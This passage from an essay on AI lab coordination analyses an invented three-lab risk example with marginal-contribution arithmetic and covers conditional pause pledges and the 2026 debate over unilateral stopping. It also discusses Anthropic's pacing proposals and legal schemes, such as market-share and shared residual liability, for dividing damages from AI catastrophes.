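Labs that can agree to stop together should ask what their joint exit would do. For a group of labs G, the answer is the marginal contribution of the whole group:

v(N) − v(N without G)

The table applies this to the invented example, where the total risk is 33.3%.

| Labs that stop | Risk afterwards | Fall in risk | Sum of their separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
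| C | 35% | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| A and B | 10% | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| A and C | 30% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| A, B and C | 0% | 33.3 | 15 |

A and B achieve more by stopping together than their separate effects suggest, because once A has gone, B's exit leaves C, the careful lab, with no competitor to hurry it. A and C achieve less together than their separate effects suggest. A's exit lowers the risk to 25%, but C's exit then raises it to 30% by leaving only B in the race, so the risk is lower if A stops alone. C's exit lowers the risk only if A and B have already gone.

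These figures assume that the labs stop for good and nobody replaces them. A pause would postpone the danger, and would reduce it only as far as the labs or others used the time well.

The group in the formula should be the labs that can actually coordinate. If A and B answer to the same regulator and C is in another country, the regulator's decision is worth 23.3 points. A's directors would underrate an agreement with B if they looked only at the 8.3 points that A controls. They would overrate it if they credited it with 33.3 points when C did not intend to join. The size of the group depends on facts such as whether the labs can communicate, check on each other and lawfully agree to slow down.

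### "We stop if they stop"

A lab can enlarge the group by making a conditional pledge, a promise to stop if certain others do. If B makes such a promise to A and A believes it, A's exit would remove 23.3 points instead of 8.3, because B would follow. B gives up little unless A stops, and A can no longer excuse continuing by saying that B would carry on regardless.

If labs A and B each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word. A pledge avoids this if it sets a date and depends on the other lab's signature. For example, each lab could promise to stop on 1 March if the other has signed by then and inspectors can confirm that both have complied.

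C has to choose more carefully than its rivals whom it promises to follow. If C pledged to stop as soon as any other lab did, it would stop when A did, and the risk would fall by 3.3 points instead of 8.3. To lower the risk, C should promise to stop only when both A and B have. This assumes C is right that it is the careful lab.

Conditional pledges may also be harder to obtain than they look. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) disputes the idea that a company will always agree to one more readily than to a pause. Irving points out that a conditional pledge commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. For example, a rival might stop its largest training runs but continue small experiments, and the company would have to decide whether that counted.

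He prefers a limited pause, in which one company stops work on new capabilities, on terms it defines itself, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals do not follow, it resumes. The ambiguity remains, because the company still has to judge whether they have followed, but by then it has paused and given them something definite to respond to.

### The dispute over stopping alone

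In the autumn of 2026, AI safety writers argued over whether a careful lab should stop without any assurance about what other labs would do. Irving was answering Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which gave the dispute its name. Under Alexander's definition, which thezvi quotes, employees of AI companies who take the danger seriously should also quit, including those who work on safety or think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own.

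Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen. He calls everything else Plan C, which mainly means that the careful companies stay in the race and do what they can. According to thezvi's summary, he thinks much of humanity's chance of success lies in Plan C. SURA would give up that chance to improve the odds of Plan A, and Alexander doubts that it would improve them.

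He would worry because a call to stop unilaterally appeals mostly to people who already take the danger seriously. In the invented example, if only C responds, the risk rises from 33.3% to 35%. If only A responded, the risk would fall, but A is the kind of lab least likely to listen.

Stopping alone could still be worthwhile for C if it might lead its rivals to stop too. C's stopping adds 1.7 points to the risk if neither rival follows and removes 33.3 points if both do. Setting aside the cases where only one follows, C should stop if the chance that both do is above about 5%. That threshold depends heavily on what we count. Suppose C also lost its influence over its rivals by stopping, so that a failed attempt added 5 points, and a successful one led only to a temporary pause that cut the risk by 10 points. The chance of success would then have to be above 33%.

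Much of the dispute is about these quantities. thezvi agrees that Plan A is best and that the uncertainty justifies preparing for both plans, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable versions of SURA would probably help Plan A, and arguably Plan C, because people who quit while raising the alarm make a pause more likely. He grants that extreme versions could damage Plan C, but rejects Alexander's suggestion that the extreme version is a consensus among people worried about AI. Irving similarly objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause and that his conclusions fail against a limited one.

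The chance that Plan C would work matters at least as much. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25% and gave a really good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he found it extremely wild to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. thezvi is unsure, but he notes that the methods might not work at all, the labs might carry them out badly, or people might handle well-aligned systems so poorly that they are doomed anyway. If Plan C is about as likely to fail as a careless race, developer C adds little by staying in, and little is lost if it stops alone.

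Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes Plan C, the careful companies race and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. He says this makes perfect sense from the inside, but amounts to the same plan as that of anyone who thinks they are the good side and must therefore get there first.

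Buterin uses Alexander's own idea against him. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin argues that Plan C is like violence in this respect. Suppose A, B and C each believe that their own danger is 10% and their rivals' is 30%. Each calculates that its presence lowers the risk by 1.7 points, so all three stay. If they are all wrong and every lab is as dangerous as A, the total risk is 40%, and each lab adds 5 points.

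Alexander could answer that some labs really are more careful, even if careless ones make the same argument. That is true, but because both make it, a lab's confidence in itself is poor evidence that it is careful. Evidence from outsiders, such as evaluators with access to several companies, would make Plan C easier to defend.

### What the companies have offered

Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that even companies that agree a slowdown would be safer do not want to slow down first. Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' conduct into account.

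In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps, each involving a larger group. The first, embedded evaluators, is the step that Anthropic took alone. The second requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. (Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.)

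He calls this pacing, which does not mean halting development. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He thinks that with current models, an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement between competing labs, but adds that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Labs that can agree to slow down can also agree on terms that suit themselves. That is a reason for governments to set the terms, though it doesn't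 show that the slowdown would be worthless.

In the second essay, published in November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Unlike a pledge conditional on what rivals do, that promise depends on Anthropic's own view of the danger. thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

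Anthropic took some steps on its own. It delayed the start of training for its next model and set an experimental 14-day wait before anyone there could use a new model for research on the capabilities of the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also said it had moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants legislation imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded by calling instead for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

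A rival cannot tell from any of this what Anthropic would do if the others offered to stop. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. thezvi presumes Amodei would not, in which case his objection is not mainly about China. If Amodei said yes, that would be the start of a conditional pledge.

### Charging for harm

Unlike a lab deciding what to do, a court dividing damages deals with harm that has already happened. Shares that add up to the total are useful to it, because victims are left short if part of the damages goes unpaid. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Thezvi quotes the passage with approval. Courts have also used bases other than fault.

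Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer who helped to cause an indivisible harm owes the victims full compensation. The victims can collect everything from whichever company has money, and that company can then try to recover the others' shares. If A and B together cause $50 billion of damage and A is bankrupt, B pays $50 billion. Neither can avoid liability by arguing that it was replaceable, because a court that treats both as causes can hold each liable for the full amount, as with the two fires that merged. The rule protects victims well, but it is hard on a solvent company that played a small part, and many American states have restricted it.

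The leading cases on market-share liability concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Years later, it caused cancer in some daughters of the women who had taken it. Around 200 companies had made DES, and few of the daughters could prove whose pills their mothers had taken.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a victim of the drug DES to sue makers that together had sold a substantial share of it. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court used national market shares and based liability on the risk that each maker had created for the public, so companies had to pay even if they could prove that their pills had not harmed the particular victim. Each maker owed only its own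 share, which left victims to bear the shares of companies that had disappeared.

*Hymowitz* comes close to charging a company for risk rather than harm, as dividing the total risk among labs would. Market share was a fair measure for DES because the makers sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so the failing-winner shares would be closer to the reasoning in *Hymowitz* than market shares would. Under the failing-winner shares in the invented example, A and B would each pay 40% and C would pay 20%.

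Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey proposed in 2013 that courts use the Shapley value to divide damages among several wrongdoers, particularly those who act one after another. Suppose A lets a system escape, and it does $30 billion of damage. B ignores public warnings and connects the system to a payment network, which causes another $20 billion. Without A there would have been no damage, so A's marginal contribution is the full $50 billion. Without B there would have been $30 billion of damage, so B's is $20 billion. Together these exceed the actual damage by $20 billion.

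The Shapley value assigns A the first $30 billion, which A would have caused alone, and splits the other $20 billion equally, because that loss required both developers. A pays $40 billion and B pays $10 billion. A weighted version can account for fault too. If the court judged B's conduct three times as bad as A's, B would pay $15 billion of the shared $20 billion and A would pay $35 billion in total. The court would also have to guess at far less than someone dividing the risk in advance, because it would know which system escaped and what happened next.

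### Shared residual liability

Dividing damages fairly does not help the victims much if one company is to blame and cannot pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that. To show how large the damage from a disaster can be, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage.

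Under his proposal, if a frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier firms would together pay the rest. He modelled it on the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as its compute, model size and AI revenue. The agency that insures American bank deposits already uses similar formulas to set banks' contributions.

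Suppose A causes $500 billion of damage and can pay $200 billion. B and C then owe the remaining $300 billion. The table shows how much each owes under each formula, in billions of dollars. The last two rows use the earlier assumption that C has a fifth of the three labs' computing power and half their revenue, and that A and B split the rest equally.

| Measure of riskiness | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|
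| Each lab's own danger (30% and 10%) | 225 | 75 |
| The same, if C cuts its danger to 5% | 257 | 43 |
| Compute | 200 | 100 |
| Revenue | 100 | 200 |

The proposal combines two of the accounts. A court first decides which firm caused the harm, under whatever liability law applies. Any unpaid remainder is then divided by average share, with each firm's share in proportion to its riskiness.

A would still pay at most $200 billion for its own catastrophe, so the rule does not directly give it more reason to prevent one. The new pressure on A comes from B and C, which now stand to lose money if A is careless. Friedman expects firms in that position to monitor one another, share alignment tools and negotiate common safety practices with outside audits. They might also insure one another, as large American law firms do, with better terms for safer members. He thinks genuine safety agreements would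 probably survive competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt, which could allow more firms to coordinate.

In Gan's model, making each lab count all the danger it creates closed 61% of the gap between racing and a common limit. Shared liability would move real companies only part of the way there, because they still couldn't pay more than they own.

The obvious objection is that careful firms pay for careless ones. Unless it makes itself safer still, C owes at least $75 billion on every measure in the table for a disaster in A's laboratory. Friedman addresses the related worry of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. His simplest safeguard is to make the other firms pay only after the firm at fault has exhausted its own money. He allows that bankrupting it might be a mistake if it was close to a safety breakthrough,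 or if less scrupulous buyers would acquire its staff and assets. In that case the other firms' payments could be loans to it. He also argues that any remaining temptation to be careless would give the other firms more reason to watch it, whereas under present law the public bears the cost.

That answer depends on whether C can influence A. Labs know little about each other's safeguards, and A may refuse an audit, so C would pay for conduct it could neither see nor change. Careful banks also pay for failed ones, but supervisors have the power to inspect banks, while no AI lab has the power to inspect its rivals. The proposal would be fairer to C if every member had to admit shared auditors, such as the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to accept.

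The formula matters just as much. On the first measure in the table, halving its own danger saves C $32 billion. If the formula used compute or revenue instead, C would save nothing by becoming safer and could cut its bill only by training or selling less. Training less might reduce the danger, but selling less would have no obvious effect on it. A regulator would find revenue much easier to measure than danger, so the formula used in practice could well penalise a careful and successful lab.

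Shared liability also raises the cost of being in the industry. Driving out A would lower the risk to 25%, but driving out C would raise it to 35%. Nor could liability cover the largest harms. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and at the rate of their combined sales in the third quarter of 2026, $27 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI would need almost 150 years to take in $16 trillion.
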